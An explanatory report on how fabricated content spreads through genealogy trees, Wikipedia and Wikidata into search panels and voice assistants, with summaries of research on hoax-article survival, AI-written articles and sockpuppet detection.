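A single bad edit can affect thousands of people. Suppose a user gives an invented father to a real man born in Virginia around 1640. If the man and each of his descendants had two children who survived to have families, the twelfth generation would have 2^12 = 4,096 people, born around the year 2000 if a generation is thirty years. Each of them would have a false ancestor, plus any forebears that somebody had invented for that ancestor. Including the eleven generations in between, the false link would affect 8,190 descendants. Marriages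 between cousins would lower these numbers, while larger families would raise them. With three surviving children each, the twelfth generation alone would have 531,441 people.

Someone in that last generation also has up to 4,096 ancestors twelve generations back, so they are unlikely to make checking this one a priority. In a shared tree, a single correct edit repairs the line for every descendant, but it does not repair private trees into which people have already copied the branch.

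### The "Shawnee Heritage" lineages

The *Shawnee Heritage* books are a self-published series of pedigrees that connect colonial American families with Shawnee, Cherokee and Powhatan ancestors. WikiTree's *Native Americans Project Reliable Sources* lists them as unreliable, along with unsourced family trees from FamilySearch and Ancestry. WikiTree also has a page headed "Shawnee Heritage Fraud". In 2016 the tribal historian of the Patawomeck Indians of Virginia called the books "very largely fabricated" and said there was no evidence that the leader Powhatan had a grandfather named Dashing Stream.

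His statement appears in *Help! FICTIONAL Entries On My Tree?!* (2024), a thread on FamilySearch's forum. The user who started the thread had found more than 57 profiles in one family's branch that seemed to come from the books. Others replied that FamilySearch was unlikely to step in, since users can make such changes themselves. One mentioned a branch that descends from Jesus through Mary Magdalene, which some users find preposterous and others accept. Another suggested pasting a warning on each fictional profile and deleting its links to relatives, and thought this might need repeating every six months.

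A second user had been doing much the same for at least five years. In *Fantasy Tree is haunting the real research in the Charles Fallin's Tree* (2025), this user described a well-documented family from Northumberland County, Virginia, to which other contributors reattached an invented chief and his relatives every few months. Any original records they cited were from South Dakota and about 200 years too late. They also claimed that the Library of Congress had a record of one marriage. According to the user, the books' author had put the pedigree on the genealogy site MyHeritage and then cited it as documentation, which would be circular.

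The user also questioned the other contributors, asking "are there really that many contributors or are they using false names?" Nobody has answered that in public. Several account names repeatedly added the same chief, which could be the work of one operator with sockpuppets, or of unconnected people who had each read the books or found the pedigree online and thought they were restoring a missing ancestor. FamilySearch's support staff leaned towards the second explanation. In replies that the user posted in January 2026, they wrote that the contributors were entering what they "sincerely believe is true", that the terms of use do not require a source, and that FamilySearch "will not evaluate sources". In these replies, the staff did not mention checking whether the accounts shared an owner. A few days later, a forum moderator said that another team was reviewing the matter and would answer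 privately.

People who add false ancestors to shared trees may be acting in good faith, because forged pedigrees are much older than the internet. Gustave Anjou, who died in 1942, sold falsified family trees to wealthy Americans, according to MyHeritage, and his publications ended up in libraries. In *Fake Royal Lines as Abuse*, a FamilySearch thread from April 2026, a user complained about a fabricated link to royalty in the 1600s. Another user pointed out that whoever entered it might have copied it from a book that a conman wrote for a rich client.

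Accusations of fraud can also upset descendants of real people. Some people who trace their descent from Cornstalk, a real eighteenth-century Shawnee leader, have objected to his inclusion in WikiTree's *Shawnee Heritage* fraud category. WikiTree includes real people in these categories if a fraud may have affected their genealogy. Its standard wording is that being listed does not make a profile fraudulent, but this may not reassure a descendant who sees the word "fraud" beside a family name.

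### Keeping people who never existed

The user who found the royal link disconnected the royals but could not delete the invented people in between, because FamilySearch now treated them as the start of the real line. WikiTree keeps profiles of invented people like these on purpose.

WikiTree's *About Frauds and Fabrications Categories* describes how members handle profiles of people who may never have existed. A member who doubts that someone existed adds a label to the profile saying so. Once confident that the person was invented, the member posts a notice on the site's forum to give others a chance to produce evidence. If no one does within a week, the label changes to "disproven existence" and the member removes the profile's connections to everyone else. One of WikiTree's projects then becomes a co-manager of the profile, and an explanation of the fabrication goes at the top of the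 page.

Deleting the profile would also delete the explanation, while the book or website behind the false claim would still be in circulation. The next person to read that source would find a gap in the tree and no sign that anyone had investigated. If the profile remains, a member who tries to create the person again should get a warning about a possible duplicate. WikiTree gives no figures for this reasoning, so it is hard to say how many re-entries the practice prevents. Cutting the connections should also help with software, since a program that copies only names and parents would miss a warning written in prose.

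According to a notice quoted in the 2024 FamilySearch thread, Geni judged a family from the *Shawnee Heritage* books to be fictional and isolated its whole tree, so users cannot merge it into the site's World Family Tree. Wikidata's editors can mark a wrong statement as "deprecated" instead of removing it, and ordinary searches then skip it.

All this takes a lot of volunteer time. WikiTree's *Category: Frauds and Fabrications* has 54 subcategories, most of them for a particular forger or family. The Goodman genealogy alone left about half a dozen volunteers with more than 2,800 profiles to sort. In the April 2026 FamilySearch thread, a user proposed a marker for profiles of people who probably never existed, and suggested that only long-term contributors be able to set it, because a vandal could otherwise use it on real ancestors.

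In *What to Expect from FamilySearch in 2026* (2026), FamilySearch promises a milder measure, which is to alert users before they make edits that seem to lower the quality of existing information. An alert may stop a careless user, but it seems less likely to stop someone who is convinced that the chief belongs in the family.

### From Wikidata to a voice assistant

Search engines, voice assistants and AI models use Wikidata, according to *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025), a paper on detecting vandalism there. The best-traced case of a false statement spreading from Wikidata involves Stan Lee, the comic-book writer, and Siri, Apple's voice assistant.

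In July 2018 a Wikidata user added a date of death to Stan Lee's entry, although he was alive. The teenage son of a writer for the film site CinemaBlend then asked Siri how old Lee was. Siri used the new date and answered, "Stan Lee died on July 2, 2018." The false date affected the answer even though the boy had asked only about Lee's age. He and his father looked for news reports of the death and found none. The father wrote about it, and Gizmodo's *Siri Erroneously Told People Stan Lee Was Dead* (2018) connected the answer to the edit in Wikidata's public history. By then somebody had corrected the entry, and the error seems to have lasted less than a day.

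Apple declined to comment, so the evidence for the last step, from Wikidata to Siri, is Gizmodo's unnamed sources and the matching dates, which together make a strong case. Gizmodo also thought the user had been removed from the site before. That might mean there were earlier accounts, but Gizmodo named none.

Entries for invented people have also stayed in Wikidata after Wikipedia's administrators deleted the articles about them. A Wikipedia editor looked up the fifteen longest-lived hoaxes then known for *Whither Wikidata?* (2015), a Signpost opinion piece critical of the project, and found that six still had active Wikidata items. One was for Gregory Namoff, an imaginary banker said to have played a small part in the Watergate scandal. Ten months after his article was deleted, a user added to Wikidata that he had died of natural causes. Only bots had ever edited the item for another hoax,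 a television show called *Double Hour*.

Dozens of websites besides Wikipedia listed Emilia Dering, a non-existent German poet, as a writer born in 1885. On the day her Wikipedia article appeared, someone claiming to be her granddaughter published a blog post with one of her supposed poems. Wikidata's volunteers may well have become better at catching such items since 2015, but this one would still be hard to catch, because a search for independent support would have turned up plenty of pages.

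Library catalogues add another possible loop. The Virtual International Authority File (VIAF), which combines libraries' records of authors' names, both supplies data to Wikidata and takes data from it. *Beyond VIAF* (Bianchini, Bargioni and Pellizzari di San Girolamo, 2021) examined this two-way relationship. If a fictional poet got into either database, the other could appear to confirm her existence. The Signpost piece warned about the loop but gave no example of an invented person whose data had completed it.

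### False deaths and other errors in search panels

Google's knowledge graph fills the information panels next to search results. It uses Wikipedia among other public sources, so an edit to the text of a Wikipedia article can become a structured statement in the graph.

At 09:47 UTC on 12 August 2026, someone rewrote the Wikipedia article on Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, to say that he had been assassinated in Seattle that day. A volunteer reverted the edit at 10:29. tbreak's *Google Search told the world Sam Altman had died* reports that a screenshot of Google's panel with the false date of death went online at 12:36, more than two hours after the revert. The same panel still described Altman as the CEO of OpenAI. At 12:39 a second account put the date back into Wikipedia, where it lasted minutes. Google removed it from the panel that day and said that vandalism of public sources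 can affect its results. Wikipedia's edit history shows to the minute how long the error lasted there, but Google publishes no equivalent record for its panel.

*Wikipedia editors save Sam Altman's life* (Kolbe, Bri and colleagues, 2026) mentions several temporary accounts that re-added the claim. One vandal may have used them all, since a person who switches browsers while logged out gets a new temporary name. The accounts could equally have belonged to strangers who had seen the screenshot and wanted to join in. None of the reports links the accounts to each other.

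This case is also a doubtful example of an AI failure. OECD's *Google AI System Displays False Death Report of OpenAI CEO* (2026), which is itself AI-generated, classifies it as an AI incident. But according to tbreak, the date came from the older, structured part of Google Search, not from an AI-written answer. In *The correction runs on a different clock*, Bax (2026) found no evidence that a language model repeated the claim after the revert, though chatbots' answers leave no public record, so some could have repeated it unnoticed. Bax also checked a report that the same thing had happened to a second AI executive a day later, and found no false death in six months of edits to that person's article.

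A Wikipedia edit may reach other systems even if it is reverted very quickly. In May 2018 someone added "Nazism" to the California Republican Party's ideologies on Wikipedia. Poynter (2018) reported that the edit was gone within a minute, but Google's panel had already copied it. Stored copies can keep an edit visible long after it is removed from Wikipedia. BuzzFeed News' *This Is Why Siri Has An Offensive Answer* traced Siri's racist reply to "What is an Indian?" to a Wikipedia edit from June 2017. Users had been noticing the reply for two months, although the Wikipedia page it linked to was blank.

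Reports of such incidents are often vague about which database was at fault. In January 2020, Siri described Israel's president as the president of the "Zionist occupation state". CBN's *Social Media Outrage After Apple’s Siri Calls Israel a ‘Zionist Occupation State’* (2020) attributed this to an edit to his Wikipedia page but cited "wikidata" as evidence. Siri also named the pop song "Despacito" as Bulgaria's national anthem, and IBTimes UK's *Siri mistakenly said the national anthem of Bulgaria is 'Despacito'* reported that the cause remained unclear.

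The number of accounts involved can also mislead. In 2018, three accounts made the edits in a prank on Donald Trump's Wikipedia article that also reached Siri. iMore's *Apple swaps Siri to web results when Trump prank whacks Wikipedia* quotes an explanation that stewards locked two of the accounts as compromised. Someone had apparently taken over other people's accounts, and better passwords would do more to prevent that than a search for sockpuppets.

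### AI tools and research that use family trees

FamilySearch now has AI tools that work directly from its tree. According to FamilySearch's *AI Research Assistant FAQ*, the assistant answers questions about a person by searching the web, starting from the information on that person's profile. Changes to the tree reach the assistant in about an hour, so if someone gives a Virginia planter a fictional chief for a father, it could soon be searching for the chief. It might well find copies of the same pedigree on other sites, and users who check its sources would have to recognise that the copies all come from one book.

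Since late 2025 FamilySearch's AI has also suggested possible parents and spouses at the ends of family lines. A volunteer who removes an invented father creates such an end. The AI could then suggest a real person from a historical record, or it could bring back the forgery if it drew on a copy of the forged pedigree. No one in the forum threads reports a forgery returning this way.

Researchers have used family trees as data for much longer. For *Learning Alternative Name Spellings* (2014), researchers at Ancestry trained a model on pairs of names that users had created by attaching historical records to people in their trees. *Tracing the Right Path* describes work by Kaplanis and colleagues, who used publicly posted trees to calculate how closely millions of pairs of people were related.

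The genetics study *The history and geographic distribution of a KCNQ1 atrial fibrillation risk allele* used about 2.9 million public family trees, which Ancestry customers had linked to their DNA tests, to map where people's ancestors were born. Each customer has a separate tree on Ancestry, so a false link does not spread automatically, but customers can copy from one another. For one set of maps, the researchers plotted only places that appeared in at least ten trees. This would remove one customer's mistake, but perhaps not a forged pedigree that hundreds have copied. They also left out ancestors born before 1700, which excluded many of the people whom forgers find easiest to invent.

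These uses show that fabricated ancestors could affect research and AI products, but there is no evidence that they have. Researchers have changed the output of AI systems by altering knowledge graphs in the laboratory, but they chose the false statements themselves. A simple first test for the *Shawnee Heritage* lineages would be to ask several chatbots who Powhatan's grandfather was and see which pages they cite.

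## Studies of large sets of hoax articles

Case reports cannot show whether a hoax like Jar'Edo Wens, which lasted almost ten years, is typical. To find out, Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) studied 21,218 hoax articles from the English Wikipedia in *Disinformation on the Web*. They relied on the community's judgment, counting an article as a hoax if a volunteer had checked it when it was new, an editor had later tagged it as a suspected hoax, and it had been deleted after a discussion.

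Wikipedia introduced "patrol", its check on new articles, in November 2007. Older articles, including Jar'Edo Wens, never went through it, so they should fall outside the set. Kumar and colleagues also left out false statements in articles about real subjects, because Wikipedia has no tag that marks a single fact as a hoax.

### How long the known hoaxes lasted

Kumar and colleagues measured how long hoaxes survived between being patrolled and being tagged as hoaxes. Volunteers patrolled 80% of new articles within an hour of creation, so the measurement usually started early. Editors tagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of patrol, 92% within a day and 96% within a month. About 1% lasted more than a year.

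Hoaxes that survived the first day were much more likely to last, with a 50% chance of staying up at least another month and an 18% chance of staying up at least another year. Patrol seems to catch most hoaxes, and the rest stay up until a reader happens to doubt them.

Few people read most of these articles. Among the 1,175 hoaxes that lasted at least a week, the median hoax got three views a day, close to the 3.5 for real articles of the same age. But 1% got 100 or more views a day, and 24 got over 10,000 views in total. Hoaxes with more views tended to disappear sooner, though the relationship was weak.

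### Why caught cases mislead

All these percentages describe hoaxes that somebody caught. They would be the same if Wikipedia contained ten undiscovered hoaxes or ten thousand.

Suppose editors have caught 100 hoaxes: 92 within a day, seven later in the first year, and one after that. Suppose too that some others are still online, all of them more than a year old. The true survival figures depend heavily on how many there are:

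| Hoaxes still undiscovered | Share of all hoaxes caught within a day | Share of all hoaxes lasting over a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 1% |
| 10 | 84% | 10% |
| 100 | 46% | 51% |

A researcher who has only the 100 caught cases will always report the top row. Medical researchers have a similar problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends, and they solve it by recording that those patients survived at least that long. Researchers can't do the same for hoaxes because nobody knows which articles are undetected hoaxes.

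Recent hoaxes add to the bias. A hoax written six months before the researchers collected their data could only be in the set if an editor caught it within those six months.

### What the long-lived hoaxes had in common

Kumar and colleagues selected 301 successful hoaxes, which had lasted at least a month and averaged at least five views a day. They compared these with hoaxes caught at patrol, ordinary real articles, and real articles that editors had wrongly tagged as hoaxes. The articles in all four groups were created on the same days.

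| | Successful hoaxes | Hoaxes caught at patrol | Real articles | Real articles wrongly tagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 134 | 105 | 71 | 81 |
| Average share of plain text | 71% | 92% | 58% | 81% |
| Median links to other articles | 11 | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| Creator's account under an hour old | 25% | 60% | 3% | 25% |

The rest of an article's source is markup, such as links, footnotes and summary boxes. Successful hoaxes had more markup than real articles wrongly tagged as hoaxes, which suggests that editors gave formatting a lot of weight. This favours hoaxers who know the house style over honest newcomers who don't.

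An article's place in the rest of Wikipedia is harder to fake. Other articles usually mention a real subject long before it gets its own page. About 60% of the real articles had such a mention, compared with 40% of the successful hoaxes and 20% of the failed ones. The search for mentions was crude and matched some titles by accident, but the timing of the mentions also differed between successful hoaxes and real articles. For 24% of the successful hoaxes, the first mention appeared less than an hour before the article itself, compared with under 5% of the real articles.

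Logged-out editors had added 45% of the first mentions of successful hoaxes, compared with 19% for real articles. Kumar and colleagues suspected that many of these editors were the hoaxers, preparing for their hoaxes without linking the edits to their own accounts. They also suspected that some of the logged-in editors who added mentions were the hoaxers' sockpuppets, but they had no way to check, so the study doesn't show how many hoaxes involved sockpuppets.

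### People against a classifier

The researchers then used these features to train a classifier, a program that sorts hoaxes from real articles. It correctly classified 92% of a test set that was half hoaxes and half real articles. The most useful features were the creator's editing history and whether the pages an article linked to also linked to one another. An article about a real bridge engineer might link to a river, a town and a railway whose own articles are already connected, but a hoaxer has to invent a plausible set of connections.

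To test how well ordinary readers spot hoaxes, Kumar and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to pick out the hoax in 320 pairs of articles, each with one successful hoax and one real article. The workers were not supposed to search the web. They chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper's conclusion gives 63%, which is the average when each worker counts equally, regardless of how many pairs they judged. The classifier scored 86% on the same pairs.

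The comparison favored the classifier, which had the creator's history and the mentions in other articles, while the raters had only the text. When the researchers restricted the classifier to an article's appearance, it scored 47%, about the same as chance, because they had matched the hoaxes and real articles on length, links and formatting. People who read the text did better than this restricted classifier. The result is better evidence for checking an article's history than for the idea that people are hopeless at spotting hoaxes, especially since a Wikipedia editor can also look things up.

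Raters were too quick to suspect articles that were short or had few links. The hoaxes they found hardest to identify were about 2.7 times as long as the easiest. They correctly judged a short, clumsily phrased article about a real Philippine radio station only 31% of the time.

Machines can now easily produce fluent writing. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgments and could not reliably tell news text by language models from news text by humans. Judging whether a machine wrote a text is a different task from recognising a hoax.

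Kumar and colleagues also ran their classifier over Wikipedia's entire revision history. It flagged an article about an imaginary popcorn entrepreneur that had been online for six years and eleven months, and an editor confirmed the hoax and deleted it. Finds like this prove that Wikipedia contained undiscovered hoaxes but don't establish how many there were.

### Attention before a hoax appears

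*The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (Elebiary and Ciampaglia, 2023) tests whether hoaxers choose subjects that people are already reading about. It compares each of 83 hoaxes, taken from a public list kept by Wikipedia's editors, with all the real articles created on the same day. A new article has no earlier readers to count, so the study measures interest in its subject by the traffic to the pages it linked to.

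An article's score is (B − A) / (B + A), where B is the median traffic in the seven days before its creation and A is the median in the seven days after. A positive score means that traffic was higher before the article was created. The researchers took each hoax's score and subtracted the average score of the real articles created on the same day.

The difference was positive for 75 of the 83 hoaxes, far too many to be chance, and it averaged 0.123, a moderate effect. If the real articles had equal traffic before and after, that average would mean about 128 views before a typical hoax for every 100 after it.

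The size of the effect is much less certain than the paper's 95% confidence interval of 0.1227 to 0.1234 suggests. An interval that narrow would require the 83 differences to be almost identical, but eight of them were not positive.

The cause is also unclear. Elebiary and Ciampaglia suggest that a burst of interest in a subject may prompt people to write hoaxes about it. But a hoax would also get a high score if traffic to the linked pages fell afterwards, perhaps because real articles lead readers to related pages and hoaxes don't.

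The list includes only hoaxes that went unnoticed for more than a month or that reliable media discussed. It therefore leaves out nearly all the hoaxes that patrollers catch at once, which make up most of Kumar's set. Calculating a typical survival time from this list would make Wikipedia's editors look very slow.

### What the text alone reveals

Wikipedia deletes most hoax articles, so researchers who want to study their wording must first find copies. Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke (2024), in *HOAXPEDIA*, gathered 311 hoax articles from earlier studies, Wikipedia's own list and the Internet Archive. They paired these with about 30,000 real articles that had similar titles, so that a program could not detect hoaxes just by learning that they are often about, say, obscure historical figures.

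The two groups were almost the same in style. The median sentence length was 22.0 words in the hoaxes and 21.2 in the real articles, and the texts were equally hard to read. Language models trained on labelled examples still found differences. The researchers scored the models by F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R) and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

With two real articles for every hoax, the best model, RoBERTa-large, had an F1 of 0.84. This fell to 0.81 with ten real articles per hoax and to 0.79 with a hundred. The scores of other models fell much more. The smaller RoBERTa-base dropped from 0.82 to 0.63, and the smallest model, Albert-base, from 0.67 to 0.11. F1 normally falls somewhat as hoaxes become rarer, and they are probably even rarer on the live site.

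Even the best result depended on each article's opening sentence. When the researchers removed that sentence, RoBERTa-large's F1 fell from 0.79 to 0.58 in the hardest test. The model then missed about half of the hoaxes, and a third of the articles it flagged were genuine. In the easiest test, F1 fell by only 0.02, from which the researchers concluded that the sentence made little difference.

Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke got better results in most of these comparisons when they ignored the text and used only the dates of edits. The classifier that used only dates scored 0.88 in the easiest test and 0.80 in the hardest, on the 164 hoaxes whose edit histories were available. Hoaxes typically had a burst of edits at the start and another at the end, with little in between. But the researchers attribute the final burst to the deletion discussion, which happens only after an editor has become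 suspicious. The classifier may partly have detected that somebody had already caught the hoax, so its score is weak evidence of how well it would detect hoaxes that nobody has noticed.

The researchers checked only that the 30,000 real articles had no hoax tag. An undiscovered hoax among them would count as real, and a model that flagged it would be scored as wrong.

They also tried general-purpose language models with up to 13 billion parameters, including Llama 2 and Llama 3. When simply asked whether an article was a hoax, these models did poorly. After further training they improved on the easier tests, but when the test had a hundred real articles per hoax, they labelled everything as real. These results are a historical baseline, since today's models are far more capable and can search for evidence. A fair retest would need new hoaxes, because current models' training data may include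 text about the famous ones.

### AI-written articles and invented references

AI can easily write articles with the length and formatting that helped earlier hoaxes survive, but most of the recent evidence concerns people who meant no harm.

Wiki Education trains new Wikipedia editors, mostly through university courses. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes how it ran all 3,078 articles its participants had created since 2022 through Pangram, an AI-text detector. Pangram flagged 178 of them, none from before ChatGPT's release. Staff spent a month reading the flagged articles and found invented references in only 7%, far fewer than they had expected. But more than two-thirds cited real, relevant sources for claims those sources did not contain, and in most of the flagged articles this was true of nearly every cited sentence.

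A reviewer looking for non-existent books would have approved most of these articles. A study like Kumar's, which depended on articles being tagged by an editor and then deleted, would also have missed some of them. Wiki Education's staff proposed deleting several because their content was entirely made up, but other editors cancelled the proposals.

New rules will make comparisons with 2016 even harder. *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* (heise online) describes a 2025 rule that lets administrators quickly delete AI-written articles with obvious signs of neglect, such as invented sources or a chatbot's remarks to its user. An AI-written hoax deleted under this rule might never get a hoax tag. In March 2026 the English Wikipedia banned adding chatbot-written text, except for translation and minor copyediting, according to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia*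 (2026).

It is also hard to tell how much AI-written text goes undetected. *TSM-Bench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 detectors on realistic tasks, such as continuing a paragraph or rewriting a biased sentence. Average accuracy was 10–40% lower than in earlier tests, which had mostly used text from simple requests to write a whole article. The study did not test Pangram, which Wiki Education considers highly accurate on Wikipedia prose. But Wiki Education says it has no good way to measure how much AI text Pangram misses, so its count of flagged articles, like a count of known hoaxes, leaves out an unknown number of undetected cases.

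An invented reference used to be a fairly strong sign of a hoax, but such references are becoming more common in scholarly writing. In an audit led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, about one in 277 biomedical papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that does not exist, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). In 2023, the rate was one in 2,828.

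Some invented papers now have genuine DOIs, the permanent codes that scholars use to identify publications. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) identifies 1,655 records with invented authors and non-existent journals on Zenodo, a research repository run by the physics laboratory CERN. Zenodo gives every upload a DOI, and Google Scholar indexes the invented names without verifying them. A hoaxer or a careless chatbot user could cite one of these records, and a program that checked only whether the DOI worked would accept the citation.

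### Estimating what nobody has found

To estimate how many errors nobody has found, researchers have to check a random sample of Wikipedia instead of starting from known cases. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) did this for contradictions. Its system, CLAIRE, takes a fact, uses a language model to search the rest of Wikipedia for conflicting passages, and shows them to a person to judge.

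Researchers ran CLAIRE on 700 facts drawn at random from the English Wikipedia. It flagged 44, and they confirmed that 23 of these (3.3% of the sample, ±1.7 percentage points) contradicted something elsewhere in the encyclopedia. They treat this rate as a minimum because CLAIRE can miss contradictions. The estimate does not depend on anyone having noticed the errors beforehand.

CLAIRE also helped eight experienced Wikipedia editors find 64.7% more contradictions per hour than they did with search engines and chatbots. It is much less reliable on its own, with correct verdicts on 69% of a separate set of 478 labelled facts. For example, it confused people who shared a name and treated harmless rounding as a contradiction.

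Most of the contradictions in the researchers' larger collection look like honest mistakes. More than half involved numbers, and many of those were off by one, often in a date. The method could still catch a deliberate false statement about a real person, such as an invented father, if another article names the real father. It would probably miss a hoax about something no other article discusses. It could also miss a set of false articles that agree with one another, like Zhemao's, unless they conflicted with an accurate article.

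A random sample of whole articles could put an upper limit on the number of hidden hoaxes, but it would have to be large. If editors thoroughly checked n random articles and found no hoaxes, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 3/n. For 700 articles, the limit would be 0.43%, or about 30,000 hoaxes among the English Wikipedia's roughly seven million articles. To lower the limit to 700 hoaxes, or one article in 10,000, they would have to check about 30,000 articles and find no hoaxes.

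## Tests of methods for linking accounts to one operator

Deleting a hoax does not stop its author from writing another, perhaps from an account nobody has linked to the first. On the English Wikipedia, volunteers look for such links in sockpuppet investigations, where most of the evidence and all the verdicts are public. Researchers have used thousands of these verdicts to train and test software that does part of this work.

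### How an investigation runs

Anyone who suspects that two accounts have the same operator can open a case on Wikipedia's sockpuppet investigations page, under the name of the oldest account. They must give evidence immediately, usually as "diffs", links that show exactly what an edit changed. For example, if three new accounts have each restored the claim that the bridge engineer was a duke's son, the person filing the case might link to the three edits and point out that all three accounts misspell the duke's name in the same way. Wikipedians call this behavioural evidence, which can also include the timing of edits, the choice of topics and the way accounts vote in disputes.

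A clerk (a volunteer who helps run the process) or an administrator then compares the accounts and judges whether one person probably controls them. If the behaviour is suspicious but not conclusive, they can ask a checkuser, a trusted volunteer with access to a tool called CheckUser that shows technical data such as the IP addresses behind an account. To protect privacy, checkusers run a check only after someone has presented clear behavioural evidence, and they almost never say publicly which IP address an account uses. According to Wikipedia's *Guide to filing cases*, they also refuse to check editors who want to prove their own innocence. A clean result would prove little, since one person can use two internet connections.

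Technical evidence also goes out of date. In *How to file a good SPI*, Blablubbs warns that if an account has not edited for years, checkusers may have nothing to compare, so the case must rest on behaviour. Administrators can block obvious, disruptive sockpuppets on behaviour alone. When a verdict confirms the suspicion, an administrator blocks the sockpuppets indefinitely and decides whether to block the main account too.

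By October 2026, investigators had identified almost 28,000 operators, according to Mantzarlis's *How to investigate potential sockpuppets and manipulation on Wikipedia* (2026). An earlier count by Wikimedia (2020) found 18,491 groups with 162,423 accounts, or nearly nine accounts per group. The work is slow, and on 11 December 2025 the investigations page listed about 80 unclosed cases, the oldest from 13 August, and carried an appeal for more administrators. In about 35 of these cases, a checkuser had already finished the technical check. Administrators may already have blocked some of the accounts involved.

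### What temporary accounts changed

On 4 November 2025 the English Wikipedia introduced temporary accounts, which hide logged-out editors' IP addresses. The accounts' names all look alike, for example "~2025-01234-78" (Bri, Soni and Oltrepier, 2025, *Temporary accounts go live and WMF board member self-suspends*). The investigations page now asks people not to report accounts merely because they have names of this kind.

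Administrators and holders of a new user right can still see the IP addresses of temporary accounts. About 780 people have this access, according to Wikimedia Foundation's *We 4.8.3 cont'd Post-TA enwiki Sentiment Survey*. In January 2026, about 12,000 editors without access reverted at least one edit by a temporary account. To decide whether two such accounts had the same owner, they had to judge by behaviour or ask someone with access. People with access may use the addresses in sockpuppet investigations but may not publicly link a temporary account to its address when explaining a block, according to Open Terms Archive's *Wikipedia clarifies rules for accessing and disclosing temporary account IP addresses*.

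The Wikimedia Foundation's *Follow-up investigation of temporary accounts deployment on large wikis* compared the 30 days before the deployment with 30 days after it on the English Wikipedia, Wikidata and two other large wikis. It found no significant change in total blocks or in blocks of registered accounts. Only the share of blocks that targeted IP addresses fell, as expected when fewer addresses are visible.

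The number of blocks could stay the same even if each one took twice as long, or if volunteers caught more vandals and fewer sockpuppets. Patrollers complained that their work was taking longer. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Estimating TA's potential impact on patrolling times* describes how staff collected records of investigations from March 2022 to January 2026 to test this complaint. The Foundation also worked on a tool that groups temporary accounts likely to be connected, and in April 2026 it surveyed 676 editors about whether patrolling had become harder. It circulated the survey report internally.

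### Writing style

Researchers outside Wikimedia can't see IP addresses, so they have worked mostly with public text and edit histories. In *A Case Study of Sockpuppet Detection in Wikipedia* (2013), Solorio, Hasan and Mizan tried to recognise operators by their writing. They collected comments left by the accounts in 77 sockpuppet investigations, of which administrators had confirmed 41 and rejected 36. The comments came from discussion pages, where people write more freely than in articles.

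Their program measured 239 features of each comment, including how often the writer used common words such as "my" or "since" and personal habits such as writing "i" for "I" or leaving out the space after a full stop. In each case, they trained the program on comments by the suspected operator and by other editors in the same discussions. The program then classified the suspected sockpuppet's comments one by one, and the majority result decided the verdict on the account.

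The program had a precision of 68%, a recall of 75% and an F1 of 0.72. Calling every suspect a sockpuppet would have given an F1 almost as high, 0.69, because most of the suspects were sockpuppets. The program's benefit is clearer from its accuracy, which was 69%, compared with 53% for calling every suspect a sockpuppet. One account it missed seems to have been a meatpuppet, whose writing style would naturally differ from the operator's.

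A larger test later that year gave almost the same result. Solorio, Hasan and Mizan's *Sockpuppet Detection in Wikipedia* (2013) reports an F1 of 73% on 623 cases, including 105 that administrators had rejected.

Many sockpuppets never write a comment. Mielinytė and Ross (2023), in *Detecting Sockpuppet Accounts in Wikipedia*, started with 20,361 blocked accounts but kept only 2,483 because the rest had never edited a discussion page. A method that needs comments would not work on the other 88%, which may well include accounts that only create articles or change facts in them.

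Mielinytė and Ross paired each remaining sockpuppet with an honest account that had been active on the same page at about the same time, then tested several methods on these accounts. The style features from 2013 detected at most 38.5% of the sockpuppets. Solorio and colleagues had designed those features to match a sockpuppet with a particular operator rather than to judge an account on its own, so this was a harsh test. RoBERTa, a language model further trained on the comments, detected 84.4% of the sockpuppets and wrongly flagged 9.8% of the honest accounts.

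### Behaviour

Matching two accounts to one operator is much easier than judging whether a single account is a sockpuppet. The best evidence for this comes from news and entertainment sites rather than wikis. In *An Army of Me*, Kumar, Leskovec and colleagues (2017) studied the comment sections of nine sites, including CNN, Breitbart and NPR, with 2.9 million users. Using anonymised IP addresses, they labelled two accounts as sockpuppets if, in at least three discussions, both had posted from the same address within 15 minutes of each other. They found 3,656 such accounts in 1,623 groups.

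The study measured its classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 0.68 for identifying whether a single account was a sockpuppet, and 0.91 for picking out which of two accounts shared an owner with a known sockpuppet.

Part of that success may be circular, because the classifier relied mainly on activity, including how often two accounts commented together, and the researchers had used shared discussions to label the accounts. The classifier may also work poorly on Wikipedia, where, as Kumar and colleagues point out, sockpuppets mainly edit articles and have less need to talk to each other.

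Wikimedia's researchers examined 996 groups of known Wikipedia sockpuppets active in 2020 to see whether accounts in the same group edited the same pages. In 59% of the groups, an investigator could start from any account and reach all the others through shared pages. In another 40%, at least one account had no page in common with the rest. Investigators had already uncovered these groups, often because the accounts edited the same page, so operators who keep their accounts on separate pages are probably more common than in this sample. The later Woodard accounts each created their article on a different language edition, so a search for shared pages on any one Wikipedia would have found nothing.

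Linking accounts by similar edits can also group strangers who share an interest. *Identifying Sock Puppets on Wikipedia* (2024), by ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, grouped 1,988 editors by the similarity of their edits. The 176 groups mostly reflected topics, and legitimate and illegitimate editors of the same article often ended up together.

Sakib and Spezzano (2022), in *Automated Detection of Sockpuppet Accounts in Wikipedia*, used both account activity and the meaning of edits to detect sockpuppets, and reached an F1 of 0.82 on a dataset with 17,000 confirmed sockpuppets. The F1 was still 0.73 when the classifier had only an account's first edit. A single edit is little evidence that two accounts share an owner, so the classifier had presumably learned to recognize suspicious first edits. Wikimedia's researchers expected that any model judging accounts individually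 would mostly find abusive accounts "that also happen to be sockpuppets". Such a model would have more difficulty detecting an account that slants an article politely.

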